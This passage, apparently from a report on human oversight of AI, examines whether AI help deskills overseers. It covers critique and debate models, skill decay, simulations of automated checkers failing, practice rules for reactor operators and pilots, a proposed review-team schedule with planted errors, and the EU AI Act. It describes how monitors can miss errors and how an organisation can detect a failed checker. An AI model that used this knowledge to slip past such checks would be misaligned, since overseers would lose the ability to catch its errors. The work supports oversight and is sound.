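People might have learned more from guiding questions. When the chatbot asked such questions, they tended to do slightly worse during the conversation (a correlation of −0.18) but better on fake items afterwards (0.29). The second correlation is barely significant, and the researchers examined around twenty conversational strategies, so some would look effective by chance. The chatbot may also have asked more questions of people who were already doing well.

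### Critics and debaters for human raters

AI developers have built some tools specifically to help overseers. In 2022, Saunders and colleagues at OpenAI trained a model to criticise summaries, and its critiques helped people find flaws they would otherwise have missed. In 2024, McAleese and colleagues, also at OpenAI, trained a model to criticise code. It caught more bugs than paid human reviewers but also reported some that didn't exist. People working with the model caught about as many bugs as it did alone and reported fewer false ones.

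In debate, two AI systems argue for different answers in front of the overseer. Khan and colleagues (2024) had people answer questions about stories they couldn't read. After following a debate between two models that had read the story, people were right 88% of the time, compared with 60% for people without this help.

These early studies mainly measured how well people judged while they had AI help. No later study seems to have tested the same people afterwards without it. This gap is surprising because developers want such tools to support human oversight of stronger models, and the test would only require some extra cases at the end of an experiment.

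Critique models may well help raters more than they teach them, because a full critique locates and explains the error for the rater. But if the critic is sometimes wrong, the rater has to check carefully before deciding whether to believe it. A critic that occasionally reports a bug that doesn't exist might therefore teach more than a perfect one, as long as somebody tells the rater which bugs were real.

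Debate leaves overseers more to do, since they can't simply copy the answer when the two systems disagree. But judging which side argues better may teach them about arguments rather than the subject. In the news study, people did much worse on fake items during conversations in which the chatbot played devil's advocate (a correlation of −0.56), and somewhat worse afterwards (−0.24). This is a small warning for debate, though in a debate the person hears both sides.

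A critique model could also release its critique in stages, first identifying the paragraph that contains a problem, then the kind of problem, and giving the full critique only after the rater has tried to explain the problem. This would follow the guided mathematics tutor, which protected students from harm but did not clearly teach them more. To test whether staged critiques teach raters more, researchers could randomly assign raters to staged critiques, full critiques, debates or no help, and a few weeks later ask them to find unfamiliar seeded errors on their own.

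### Expert suggestions for novice tutors

*Tutor CoPilot* (Wang, Ribeiro and colleagues, 2024) tested an AI tool that advises tutors while they work. The study included 783 tutors who taught mathematics by text chat to children at US schools. About half, chosen at random, received the tool, which drew on how experienced teachers reason about pupils' mistakes. When a tutor pressed a button, it offered three possible replies, which the tutor could edit, replace or ignore.

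Over about seven weeks, pupils whose tutors had the AI tool passed the short test at the end of a lesson in 66% of sessions, compared with 62% for pupils whose tutors did not. Among the lowest-rated tutors, the rates were 65% with the tool and 56% without it. Tutors with the tool asked pupils to explain their reasoning more often and gave generic praise less often.

The paper describes the tool as building tutors' skills, but the trial didn't test this. The tutors had the tool throughout, so they may just have been sending its suggestions. Wang and colleagues leave the question of what tutors retain to future research. Their estimate that using the tool raised a pupil's chance of passing by 14 percentage points assumes that access made no difference in sessions where the tutor didn't press the button. That assumption would be wrong if tutors had learned to ask better questions on their own.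 Taking the tool away from a random group of tutors for a week would directly test whether they had.

*AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students* (Google's LearnLM team and Eedi, 2025) reports a later trial in which tutors oversaw an AI. LearnLM, a Google model trained for teaching, drafted messages to pupils on Eedi, an online mathematics platform. Seventeen experienced tutors checked every draft before a pupil saw it and sent 74% unchanged. When they later reviewed the drafts they had edited or rewritten, they found five factual errors, or 0.1% of all 3,617 drafts. That count would leave out any errors in the drafts they had sent unchanged.

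Three of the five tutors interviewed said the work had taught them something. One had previously tried to identify pupils' misconceptions for them, and noticed that LearnLM instead asked pupils what had led them to their answer. Another compared the work to watching a colleague teach. These tutors had at least six years' experience, so they could probably recognise a good question, but a novice might not.

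The researchers didn't measure whether the tutors' teaching improved. Their records might contain some evidence, because the platform randomly assigned sessions either to LearnLM with a supervising tutor or to a tutor working alone. At least one tutor seems to have worked both kinds of session, and recalled being disappointed when one came without AI suggestions. If tutors asked more probing questions in later solo sessions than in earlier ones, that would suggest they had learned from the drafts they were checking.

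## How much unaided practice overseers need

AI help can teach overseers some things, but they also have to practise without it to cope when it fails. How much unaided practice they need depends on how quickly unused skills fade and how long they take to rebuild.

### How quickly unused skill fades

The best-known figures come from a 1998 meta-analysis by Winfred Arthur and colleagues, who combined 189 results from 53 articles that measured people's performance before and after a period without practice. *A Meta-Analytic Investigation of Procedural Skill Retention and Decay* (Tatel, 2023) reports that people in these studies lost almost nothing in the first day but roughly 1.3 standard deviations after more than a year. The average loss was larger on cognitive tasks (1.15) than on physical ones (0.75), and larger for accuracy (1.02) than for speed (0.33). The larger loss of accuracy is discouraging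 because overseers need to make correct judgments.

These averages don't form a reliable forgetting curve. About half the results came from gaps of a week or less, and only 2% from gaps of more than a year. The average loss was 1.01 standard deviations after one to seven days but only 0.65 after one to three months. People don't regain skill just by waiting, so the difference probably reflects the tasks researchers chose for each interval, some of which involved memorising nonsense syllables.

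Tatel gathered a newer and larger set of 457 sources, but limited it to skills that involve physical movement. The journal version, *Procedural skill retention and decay* (2025), estimates that people who stop practising lose half the accuracy they gained from training after about 6.5 months, and half the speed they gained after about 13 months. If the trend continued, they would lose the whole gain in accuracy after about 15 months. Accuracy declined more slowly when people had occasional chances to use the skill, which in some studies just meant taking an earlier test. An employer's unaided tests might therefore help preserve the skill they measure.

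Reviewing an AI's work takes little physical skill, and the research on mental skills is harder to apply. *Factors Influencing Knowledge and Skill Decay in Organizational Training*, a meta-analysis of workplace training, found more decay on more cognitively demanding tasks but only modest decay on complex ones. Code review is both cognitively demanding and complex. *A Comparison of Individual and Team Skill Acquisition, Retention (Decay), and Reacquisition* (Arthur, Naber and colleagues, 2025) cites one experiment in which people who had learned a complex command-and-control simulation lost only 0.11 standard deviations after eight weeks without practice.

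Complex skills may last longer because people learn them more deeply. But tests of complex skills also take longer, which gives people time to relearn during the test. An overseer may not have time to relearn, because the first serious error after a checker fails could be the one that does harm.

Relearning a skill can take less practice than learning it the first time. Early twentieth-century psychologists found this when they taught themselves to type or juggle, stopped for months or years, and then tried again, although they did worse at first. A reviewer who is out of practice may therefore need only a refresher instead of the full training needed by someone who never learned the task.

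### Treating skill as a reserve

Gan and Gan model an organisation's ability to catch errors without its automated checker as a reserve that shrinks unless people keep adding to it:

next period's capability = *q* × current capability + newly effective practice and training

Here *q* is the share of skill that people retain from one period to the next. d′ measures how well they separate faulty work from sound work, and capability is the amount their expertise adds to d′ squared. Practice counts only if it improves later detection, so a record of course attendance isn't enough.

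Capability stays level when practice and training replace exactly what people lose. In Gan and Gan's simulated organisation, people who catch half of all errors without the checker have a capability of 2.46. They lose 15% of it each period, so practice and training must add 0.37. To catch 90% of errors, they would need a capability of 8.31, and practice and training would have to add 1.25 each period, more than three times as much.

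An employer could use the same arithmetic to plan practice. If each half-day of unaided review with feedback added 0.06 to a team's capability, the team would need about six half-days per period to keep catching 50% of errors, and about 21 to keep catching 90%. These numbers are illustrative, and later sessions would probably add less than earlier ones.

The employer would have to estimate both the loss and the benefit of practice by testing people repeatedly. If people kept 53% of their capability after six months without practice, the monthly survival rate would be about 90%, because 0.9⁶ is 0.53. (Losing half in 6.5 months, the estimate for accuracy in physical skills, also works out at about 10% a month, but it uses a different scale.)

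No single practice schedule fits everyone, even in safety-critical jobs. Gan and Gan cite a 2020 review by Vlasblom and colleagues, which found that how well people retain competence depends on their initial training, their practice or refreshers, and the complexity of the task.

### Why a better checker can leave less skill

The better the checker, the less an organisation gains from its people's skill while the checker is working. Suppose training raises the simulated team's capability by one unit, from 2.46 to 3.46. By Gan and Gan's formula, the number of extra errors the team catches out of every 1,000 is about:

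- 110 with no checker
- 67 with a weak checker
- 1 with a strong checker

The training costs the same in each case, so an organisation with a strong checker has little reason to pay for it except to guard against the checker failing.

Gan and Gan simulated three organisations that differed only in the quality of their checker. Each expects skill to fade, bears all the harm from missed errors, and chooses the amount of practice and training that minimises its total expected cost. The table shows how they perform when the checker fails after working for a long time.

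| Checker | Routine work kept for practice | Errors caught with checker | Errors caught when it first fails | Errors caught ten periods later |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Weak | 100% | 86.8% | 75.0% | 77.8% |
| Medium | 31% | 91.1% | 50.0% | 74.6% |
| Strong | 0% | 99.3% | 21.5% | 71.5% |

The strong checker raises normal detection from 86.8% to 99.3%, but it lowers detection from 75.0% to 21.5% when the checker first fails. Even people without specialist training would catch 12.6%. Most of the gap closes within ten periods because the organisation starts rebuilding its skill immediately.

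In all three organisations, the checker is unavailable a fifth of the time. The organisation with the strong checker misses fewer errors over the long run than the one with the weak checker (8.8% compared with 15.0%), but more during interruptions (41.3% compared with 23.0%). An organisation that can't accept that higher miss rate during interruptions needs a minimum standard for unaided performance as well as a good average. In the simulation, requiring that people always be able to catch at least 50% of errors unaided adds about 15% to the costs of the organisation with the strong checker and nothing to the costs of the others.

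Organisations may keep even less skill if other people suffer from their mistakes. With the medium checker, an organisation that bears only 30% of the harm catches 23% of errors instead of 50% when the checker first fails. A company whose AI system could harm the public might similarly underinvest in its overseers unless regulation or liability gives it a reason not to.

Gan and Gan chose the numbers for illustration, so the direction of the effect is more informative than its size. A better checker also doesn't always make human skill less valuable. Some tools may produce warnings that only an expert can interpret, and improving those tools could be a reason to train more experts.

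### Why retraining can come too late

In the simulation, new training takes effect in the next period, but a real reviewer may need much longer to become competent. Gan and Gan give an example in which people lose 10% of their capability each period, and training that starts when the checker fails only begins to help four periods later. If the organisation needs a capability of 1 and starts with exactly 1, it has 1, 0.9, 0.81 and 0.729 in the four periods before the training helps. To have 1 left in the last of these periods, it must start with:

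1 ÷ 0.9³ = 1.372

The exponent is three because capability falls three times between the first period and the fourth. More generally, if training takes *L* periods to help, the organisation must start with the required capability divided by *q* to the power of *L* − 1. With the same 10% loss per period and a twelve-period delay, it would need to start with about 3.19 times the required capability.

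The organisation needs a smaller reserve if the interruption ends early or if checking work by hand keeps people in practice. Steady training that is already under way also reduces the reserve needed, which a promise to retrain people in an emergency can't do. If the training adds 0.1 each period, it exactly replaces the 10% loss from a capability of 1, and the organisation needs no extra reserve.

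The length of each outage matters, as well as how often the checker is down. A checker that fails one working day in five and one that fails for ten straight weeks each year are both unavailable about a fifth of the time. A team might be able to postpone its reviews for a day, but probably not for ten weeks.

### When people choose how much to rely on AI

Gan and Gan's organisation decides how much its people practise. In other models, people decide for themselves how much to use AI, and their choices change their skill. Huang and Vishnoi (2026), in *Path Dependence under Adaptive AI Delegation*, use two equations:

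change in skill = *s*(1 − *s*) × [(1 − *p*)(1 − *s*) − Δ*ps*]

change in reliance = κ*p*(1 − *p*) × [(1 − *s*)² − (1 − *a*)²]

The person's skill *s* and the AI's skill *a* both run from 0 to 1, and *p* is the share of tasks the person gives to the AI. The number Δ sets how strongly delegation erodes skill, and κ sets how quickly people adjust *p*. In the first equation, people learn from the tasks they do themselves and lose skill from those they delegate. In the second, they delegate more when the AI is better than they are and less when it is worse.

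Under these rules, two similar people can end up with opposite outcomes. With the paper's standard settings (*a* = 0.5 and Δ = 2), skill and delegation stay constant when someone has a skill of 0.5 and delegates a third of their tasks. If they delegate slightly more, their skill falls below the AI's, which leads them to delegate still more, until they have no skill left and delegate everything. If they delegate slightly less, their skill rises and they eventually stop using the AI. A more capable AI makes the unskilled outcome more likely because people are inclined to delegate even at higher levels of skill.

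The spiral can't occur if an employer fixes the share of tasks that people do themselves. Skill then settles at a single level:

*s* = (1 − *p*) ÷ (1 − *p* + Δ*p*)

However, that level depends heavily on Δ. If people do 20% of tasks unaided, their skill settles at 11% of the maximum when Δ is 2, but at 71% when Δ is 0.1. Huang and Vishnoi don't claim to have calibrated the model to real behaviour, so an employer can't use it to determine whether 20% is enough.

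Park, Kim and Han (2026), in *The enrichment paradox*, recommend that people do 20% of tasks without AI, which preserved 92% more capability than the baseline in their simulation. But nearly doubling the baseline may not be enough if the baseline is close to zero. They also used a single result in each of four fields to estimate how quickly skill fades, which leaves no other data within a field to check the estimate. For aviation, they treated a finding that 38% of pilots failed certain awareness tasks as a 38% loss of capability. For medicine, they counted the whole fall in detection at the Polish colonoscopy clinics as lost skill, although less careful searching or a change in patients could explain it.

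Park and colleagues also fitted their model to maths scores from 15 countries, using internet adoption as a measure of reliance on technology. The fit was close, but many other things changed as these countries went online, so their 20% figure is better treated as a hypothesis to test than as a target.

In the model in *Human-AI Productivity Paradoxes* (Aouad, Lykouris and Zhong, 2026), people weigh the value of extra output against the extra effort it takes, and the effort they put in builds their future skill. When better AI help lets them put in less effort, they may lose so much skill that their output eventually falls despite the help.

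The paper shows that output can also fall without any loss of skill. Suppose an AI system gets better at the tasks it handles but still fails just as often. People who expect it to do more of the work put in less effort, so they have less of their own work to fall back on when it fails. Under some conditions, they lose more output in these failures than they gain the rest of the time. An overseer faces a similar risk if a checker performs so well when it works that the overseer sees less reason to prepare for its occasional failures.

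All of these models assume that doing a task builds or maintains skill. Short experiments in mathematics and programming partly support this, and decay research shows that unused skills fade. But the models also depend on how quickly overseers' skill fades and how overseers change their reliance as it does, and neither has been measured well. Huang and Vishnoi suggest recording how many tasks people delegate over time and occasionally giving them random tasks to do alone, which would make it possible to estimate both.

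Some of the conclusions are also built into the assumptions. Huang and Vishnoi prove that someone who starts out less skilled than the AI will eventually perform worse than they would have without it. Their proof assumes that people who practise alone get ever closer to perfect skill, so they eventually overtake any imperfect AI. That assumption might be reasonable for school arithmetic, but it is doubtful for someone checking a model already much more capable than they are.

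Overseers also have to review the tasks they hand over. If the model is changed so that people learn from the AI's work, those who delegate everything keep some skill instead of losing it all, but there are still separate high-skill and low-skill outcomes.

### Practice rules for reactor operators and pilots

Some regulators set a minimum amount of practice. US federal regulations (eCFR) require people licensed to operate nuclear power reactors to work at least seven 8-hour shifts or five 12-hour shifts every quarter to keep their active status. This is 56 to 60 hours, or about 11% of a full-time quarter.

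Most shifts are presumably uneventful, so time on shift may not prepare operators for emergencies. Gan and Gan explain that operators must therefore also pass an operating test every year and practise specified abnormal events, on a simulator if necessary. Those who fall short of the minimum must complete 40 hours of supervised work before resuming their duties.

US airline pilots must have made at least three takeoffs and landings in the previous 90 days in the type of aircraft they fly. This rule ensures some recent experience but sets no minimum amount of manual flying, so a pilot could meet it while leaving most of each flight to the autopilot. In 2016, the Inspector General found that the Federal Aviation Administration was poorly placed to know how often pilots flew by hand and had no process to ensure that pilots trained to use and monitor automation stayed proficient at manual flying.

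Employers could count unaided reviews fairly easily, because review software can record whether an overseer saw the checker's results before giving a verdict. But they couldn't tell from that record whether the overseer had consulted another chatbot, or whether the practice had helped.

Gan and Gan suggest borrowing three parts of the reactor rules for AI oversight: a minimum amount of unaided checking, regular unaided tests, and a supervised return for people who fall below the minimum. They would set the minimum by the share of errors people need to catch, not by a fixed number of hours. For example, a team might review code without the checker for four hours a month. If the team can no longer catch enough errors, its employer should increase the hours or improve the training. If it easily passes the unaided tests, four hours may be more than it needs.

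The kind of practice matters too. Arthur, Naber and colleagues trained 27 three-person teams on a simulated oil-rig rescue, with each member controlling either the rig workers, the helicopters or the boats. The teams returned after an average of 73 days without practice. Teams whose members first did a mission alone, controlling everything, lost less team skill than teams that went straight into a team mission. Practising as a team didn't have the same benefit for individual performance. The participants were university students playing a game, but the result suggests that overseers who normally share a review should sometimes do the whole review themselves.

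### Alternatives to more practice

Organisations don't have to rely entirely on their overseers' unaided skill. If a second checker still works when the first one fails, people may need to do little or nothing. But two checkers that run on the same model or cloud service could easily fail together, so the backup should share as little as possible with the original.

Delaying a decision or suspending the service can also reduce the skill people need. Overseers can often pause a coding agent, whereas a pilot can't pause an aircraft in flight. Pausing is less useful if the agent is running something that people urgently need, such as a hospital's computer systems. The organisation should decide in advance which work can wait and for how long.

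The remaining option is to accept more false alarms. The table shows, for two false-alarm rates, how many errors Gan and Gan's simulated organisations catch when the checker first fails.

| Usual checker | 5% false alarms | 20% false alarms |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Medium | 50.0% | 78.9% |
| Strong | 21.5% | 50.6% |

Reviewers catch more errors here only because they reject work on weaker suspicion. To catch 90% of errors, they need about half as much capability if they accept a 20% false alarm rate instead of 5% (4.26 instead of 8.31).

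Accepting a higher false-alarm rate lets overseers catch more errors, but they also hold up more sound work. Suppose the organisation with the medium checker reviews 1,000 code changes, 20 of which contain errors. Raising the false-alarm rate from 5% to 20% lets it catch about 16 errors instead of 10, but it also holds up 196 sound changes instead of 49. The extra delays might be worthwhile for a few days if the errors could expose customers' data, but not for months if the changes only affect the colour of a button.

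These options only help once someone knows that the checker has failed. A checker can keep approving work that has changed in ways its developers never tested, and then nobody has a reason to bring in a backup, pause the agent or become stricter. One way to detect this is to have overseers do some of their unaided practice on random samples of current work that the checker has already approved, without showing them its verdict. If they start finding errors, the employer learns that the checker is missing them.

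## Organising oversight work so that people learn from it

Unaided practice, audits and planted errors all take time from a working week that is usually already full. An employer has to decide who does this work and when, and how to stop people from rushing through it. Knowing how people experience oversight work in jobs that weren't designed for learning helps with these decisions.

### What the job is like

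In *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (Faas, Kerstan and colleagues, 2025), 12 people with grading experience oversaw an AI system that had marked student tests. They had 20 minutes for 82 answers, or less than 15 seconds each, but most started by regrading every answer and comparing their marks with the AI's. They found this slow and frustrating, and afterwards thought it better to focus on some answers, such as those with full marks or none, or those where a harsh mark would fail a student. One participant blamed the layout of the answers for a return to old grading habits.

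Regrading can help people keep their skills, because it is practice at the task the AI has taken over. The problem is that people tried to regrade every answer. An employer could set aside a few cases for full regrading and have people check the rest selectively. The software can help by showing which cases to regrade in full. Two of the four groups designed screens without an accept button for each test, which the researchers suggest discourages people from regrading everything.

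The researchers combined these findings with SMART, a model from organisational psychology. In this model, good work is stimulating, gives people a sense of mastery, leaves them some autonomy, connects them with others and makes tolerable demands.

*What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work* (Faas, Dargasz and colleagues, 2026) used the same model to study eight tutors on a university statistics course for three months. An AI assistant discussed exercises with 159 students. Each tutor reviewed at least five of its conversations a week and commented on how it should have behaved. Between the fifth and ninth weeks, only one tutor's questionnaire answers showed an increase in how competent they felt. The tutors found the work repetitive, and most couldn't tell whether their comments had any effect. For the first two months the comments had none, because the lecturer wanted to check their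 quality before letting them change the assistant.

In the ninth week, the researchers revised the assistant's instructions based on the tutors' comments and added five features to the review software. The tutors particularly liked a filter that let them choose which conversations to review and a page for sharing interesting ones with each other. Seven of the eight tutors then rated their mastery higher than before, and the eighth gave the same rating.

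These ratings measure how competent the tutors felt. Nobody tested whether they had become better at spotting the assistant's mistakes. The changes were also made all at once, so the ratings can't show which one helped, and the tutors used the new software for only about three weeks. But the complaint about invisible effects probably applies to many people who rate AI outputs, since they may never hear what happened to their verdicts.

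The tutors also lacked a shared standard. One noticed that they had treated something as a problem in one chat and its opposite as a problem in another. Faas and colleagues argue that better software can't fix this, because somebody has to decide how the assistant should behave. Overseers also need that decision in order to learn, because without a standard nobody can tell them that a verdict was wrong.

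Some tutors enjoyed the work because they learned from the assistant's answers, but the researchers are wary of encouraging this. An overseer who learns a subject from the system they are reviewing may learn its mistakes and lose the independent judgment that makes the review worthwhile.

### Six groups of measures

Mitchell and colleagues list six groups of measures that might keep overseers attentive and skilled. They did not test any of these measures themselves. The table adds a rough judgment of what each group mainly protects and how good the evidence is.

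| Group | Examples | Mainly protects | Evidence so far |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Strategic friction | Recording a verdict before seeing the AI's; answering a question before approving | Attention now, and skill if people make a real attempt | Experiments show less overreliance in some settings, with mixed results for learning |
| Decision design | Limits on what an agent may do alone; reviewing related actions as one batch; automated pre-checks | Attention now | Refusals of a dangerous command fell as prompts piled up, which shows the problem but not that batches solve it |
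| Behavioural monitoring | Tracking review times and disagreements; planted errors; audits | Attention now, and skill if people get feedback | Planted targets improved detection in laboratory searches; tracking mainly gives warning |
| Training and exercises | Unaided work; learning how AI output goes wrong; noticing one's own fatigue | Skill later | Short courses improved recognition of AI-generated images; research on forgetting supports regular practice |
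| Workload and scheduling | Breaks; shifts; rotating between aided and unaided work | Attention now, and skill if the rotation includes unaided work | Mostly inference from how attention fades |
| Role design | Choosing people with expertise; keeping approval away from those who benefit from it; rewarding careful work | Both | Mostly argument |

Most of the measures on the list protect attention, which is easier to restore than skill. Employers need measures for both, because a rested reviewer with a well-designed screen still can't find a fault in code written in a language they don't know, and an expert who has stopped reading the code won't find it either.

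Some measures also depend on the overseer's judgment at the time. A tired reviewer can answer a question such as "what assumption does this approval rest on?" with a few empty words. Breaks, rotations, audits and planted errors go ahead however tired the reviewer is, which Mitchell and colleagues consider an advantage. They recommend using several measures together, since no single one is likely to be enough.

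### One team's week

The following arrangement is a proposal. Its quantities are illustrative, and nobody has tested it as a whole.

Five experienced reviewers at a software company check code changes written by AI agents. Each spends 32 hours a week on this, 160 hours in total, and the rest of the week on breaks and other work. The agents produce 800 changes a week. Under rules the team agreed in advance, 560 low-risk changes, such as corrections to wording, go only to an automated checker. The other 240 go to the reviewers, who spend about half an hour on each.

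Code changes that affect payments or logins go to whoever knows that code best. The software assigns the rest at random, because people who choose their own cases may avoid the hard ones. Some participants in the grading workshops wanted to check whatever was easiest or most fun. Reviewers can still choose what order to work in, but they don't approve changes that they asked an agent to make.

For 48 of the 240 changes, the software hides the AI's critique until the reviewer has written down a verdict and the main reason for it. Every reviewer also gets two extra changes a week, each containing a planted error. The software shows an explanation of the error as soon as the reviewer gives a verdict, and blocks the faulty change from release. Reviewers take turns preparing these errors, basing some on real faults the team missed, and swap them with another team so that nobody reviews their own.

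On Wednesday, each reviewer works without AI help and spends an hour on each of two changes that the automated checker has already approved. If 2% of such changes were faulty, reviewers examining ten a week would come across a faulty one only about every five weeks, so the main benefit is practice. On Friday, everyone fixes a small bug by hand. During the week, 12 finished reviews, some approvals and some rejections, go to a second reviewer who can't see the first verdict.

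The team meets for an hour on Thursday. They discuss an error someone missed, a change someone wrongly rejected, and a case on which two reviewers disagreed. If the disagreement is about what counts as a fault, the team leader decides and writes the decision down. The leader also reports how the developers have changed the agents in response to earlier verdicts, which the statistics tutors would have liked to know.

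Gaube and colleagues distinguish real-time oversight, in which someone corrects a single output, from systemic oversight, in which someone looks for patterns across many outputs and changes the system. The Thursday meeting gives the same people some experience of both.

| Activity | Amount | Hours |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary reviews | 240 changes, 30 minutes each | 120 |
| Writing a verdict first | 48 of those changes, 5 extra minutes each | 4 |
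| Reviewing planted errors | 10 changes, 30 minutes each | 5 |
| Preparing planted errors | One reviewer | 3 |
| Unaided reviews | 10 changes, 1 hour each | 10 |
| Second readings | 12 changes, 30 minutes each | 6 |
| Fixing a bug by hand | 5 people, 1 hour each | 5 |
| Thursday meeting | 5 people, 1 hour each | 5 |
| Total | | 158 |

The team also needs a rule for when someone should retrain. Over a 13-week quarter, each reviewer sees 26 planted errors. If reviewers normally catch 60% of them, or about 16, and the team retrains anyone who catches ten or fewer, a reviewer whose skill hadn't changed would have about a 2% chance of scoring that low through bad luck. With five reviewers, the team would retrain someone unnecessarily in about one out of every ten quarters. It would also miss about half of the reviewers whose true catch rate had fallen to 40%.

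A low score is therefore a reason to sit down with the reviewer and supervise some of their work, but it is too weak a basis for punishing them. The team's combined score on 130 planted errors is better evidence of a general decline. The leader should also look at the second readings, in case someone has kept their score up by rejecting sound work. Whatever the scores, a new version of the agent could also trigger training, since its mistakes may be different, and so could a reviewer's return from a long absence.

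A team that rates chatbot answers could use much the same plan with shorter cases. The plan doesn't suit a developer who works alone and approves their own agent's actions, because they want the task finished and have no colleague to take over the approval. Firm limits on what the agent may do, and a second person's check on anything consequential, would probably help more in that case.

### How beginners become overseers

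All five reviewers in this example learned to program before agents wrote most of the code. Their successors will have fewer chances to learn, because agents now write many of the small changes that companies used to give to beginners.

Surgical trainees had a similar problem when hospitals bought robots. *Shadow Learning* (2019) draws on Matthew Beane's two years of observing traditional and robotic surgery, and on interviews from 13 leading US teaching hospitals. In traditional surgery, trainees helped with operations and gradually did more of the work, and most learned well. A surgeon using a robot needs much less help, so trainees did far less in robotic operations.

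Only a minority of the trainees in robotic surgery became competent. This minority specialised in robotic technique early, did less general training as a result, and rehearsed away from the operating theatre. They also found chances to operate near the limit of their ability with less supervision than hospital norms and policies called for. Beane called this "shadow learning" because it happened largely out of sight.

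The surgical robots weren't autonomous, so the comparison with AI is loose. But in both cases the technology lets an expert work without a beginner's help, and the beginner loses a way of learning that used to happen without planning. Software teams show early signs of this. Most of the developers Newman and colleagues asked saw reviewing as less of a chance to mentor, and the programmers Shen and Tamkin studied learned less with AI help. Neither result shows how many beginners will fail to become good reviewers. Finding that out would require following them for years.

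Companies shouldn't rely on beginners to find practice in secret. The team above could plan a beginner's first year openly, again as an untested proposal:

1. For three months, the beginner writes small changes by hand, compares them with an agent's version, and studies faults that someone has already marked and explained.
2. For the next three months, the beginner also reviews eight changes a week that an experienced colleague is reviewing. Both write their verdicts separately and then spend 15 minutes comparing them. This would use the two hours the team has left, and only the colleague's verdict counts.
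3. After six months, the beginner gives real verdicts on simpler changes, and a colleague reads every one of them again.
4. The beginner becomes a full reviewer after catching as many unfamiliar planted errors as the team normally does, without rejecting more sound work.

The early stages are deliberately inefficient, since an agent could write the small changes in minutes. A company that looks only at this year's output will be tempted to skip these stages and hire experienced reviewers instead. If many companies do that, there will eventually be fewer experienced reviewers to hire.

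### Lost speed, annoyance and surveillance

The team spends 38 of its 158 hours on something other than ordinary reviews. In that time it could have reviewed another 76 changes. For 16 of those hours, the team does unaided reviews and second readings, which also check real work for errors, so a careful company might want them anyway.

The arrangement probably wouldn't save as much time as it takes if it only caught ordinary bugs. If 2% of the 240 changes are faulty and reviewers miss 40% of the faults, they miss about two a week. If each missed fault takes 40 hours to repair, the team would have to prevent about one a week, or half its misses, to make up the time. The full plan is easier to justify where a single fault could do serious harm, or where people have to cope if the automated checker fails. Elsewhere, a company could begin with the written verdicts, planted errors and weekly meeting,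 which take 17 hours.

Reviewers may also dislike the extra steps. Mitchell and colleagues point to early evidence that users like systems less when those systems reduce overreliance, so a software maker that adds such steps may lose customers to one that doesn't. The purpose of the effort may matter as well as the amount. The statistics tutors found the workload manageable, but one complained that it was "time-consuming for the wrong reasons". Reviewers might accept extra steps more readily if they can see what they learn from them or how their verdicts affect the outcome.

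Measuring people's oversight creates another problem because it is a form of workplace surveillance. An employer could collect review times to see when people need a break, and later use them to decide whom to dismiss. Mitchell and colleagues also warn of Goodhart's law, which says that a measure tends to become less reliable once people have a reason to improve their scores. Reviewers can leave a page open while they do something else if the employer treats short reviews as a bad sign, or ask pointless questions if it treats questions as a sign of care.

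Output targets do more direct harm. If a company pays reviewers per verdict, one who approves each change after three minutes earns ten times as much per hour as one who takes thirty. Most missed errors are never traced back to the reviewer, so the careless one may look better for months. Mitchell and colleagues recommend dropping targets that discourage scrutiny and rewarding high-quality oversight instead.

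But a company can't reward quality without measuring it, which brings back the surveillance. A reasonable compromise would be to share individual scores only with the reviewer and whoever trains them, and to give managers the team's results. The company should tell reviewers in advance that some changes contain planted errors and how it will use the scores. Managers lose some control over individuals this way, but reviewers have less reason to hide their mistakes, and the Thursday meeting depends on reviewers admitting them.

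The people whose data passes through the AI system also have privacy interests. The tutors wanted more contact with students, which made the work feel worthwhile, but Faas and colleagues note that it would also let them see more of what individual students had written to the assistant.

### What the EU AI Act requires

Employers in the European Union have some legal duties concerning overseers' competence. Article 4 of the AI Act covers anyone who provides or deploys an AI system. Its original wording, reproduced in Better Regulation's *Article 4 AI literacy*, required them to take measures to ensure, as far as they could, "a sufficient level" of AI literacy among their staff.

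In July 2026, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) weakened this duty. Under the weaker version, which already applies, companies must take measures to support the development of AI literacy, but they don't have to guarantee that any individual reaches a particular level. According to the regulation's preamble, the stricter duty didn't suit every company and was a particular burden for smaller ones.

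Two other articles deal with oversight itself, but only for high-risk AI systems. Article 14, in the European Commission's online text, mainly covers how providers design these systems. Overseers must be able to understand a system's capacities and limits, interpret its output correctly, remain aware of automation bias, and override or stop the system. For remote biometric identification, such as finding a person by their face, at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it. Some police and border work is exempt from this rule.

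Article 26 of the EU AI Act requires organisations that use high-risk AI systems to assign oversight to people who have "the necessary competence, training and authority", and to give them the support they need.

The July amendments postponed Articles 14 and 26 without changing their wording, so neither applied as of December 2026. Both will apply from 2 December 2027 to systems that are high-risk because of their use, such as those that grade students, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in certain products covered by existing EU safety law. Systems on the market before the relevant date are exempt unless their design changes significantly, but those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030.

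None of the three articles sets a minimum amount of practice, requires regular tests, or specifies what share of errors an overseer should be able to catch. Article 26 leaves organisations free to arrange the work and doesn't explain how they should check that someone who was competent at the start is still competent two years later. US reactor operators, by contrast, have to work a minimum number of shifts and pass a test every year. The opinion piece from the World Economic Forum argues that a law can guarantee the chance to intervene but not the ability to tell when it is necessary. It recommends that rules require overseers to demonstrate that they can override the system, and require institutions to provide structured practice without AI.

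The European Commission could fill some of the gaps through guidelines, and the July amendments added Article 26 to the provisions the guidelines should cover. The draft guidelines that Vogel (2026) describes in *AI Act Update* address the earlier question of which systems count as high-risk. Ordinary code review probably doesn't involve a high-risk system, so the five reviewers' employer would have only the weakened duty in Article 4.

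## Whether human learning can keep pace with stronger models

Overseers whose skills stay the same can fall behind, because the models they check keep improving. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, tracks this improvement with time horizons. A model's time horizon is the length of task it completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that time horizons on METR's tasks, most of which involve software, double about every 3.6 months. The best public models now reach up to 27 hours on new tasks with checkable answers, compared with about an hour in March 2025.

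At that rate, time horizons grow about tenfold in a year and a thousandfold in three. Doctors and engineers take years to become experts. If the trend continued, someone who began three years of training now would finish when models could handle tasks that take a person 27,000 hours, or about 13 years of full-time work.

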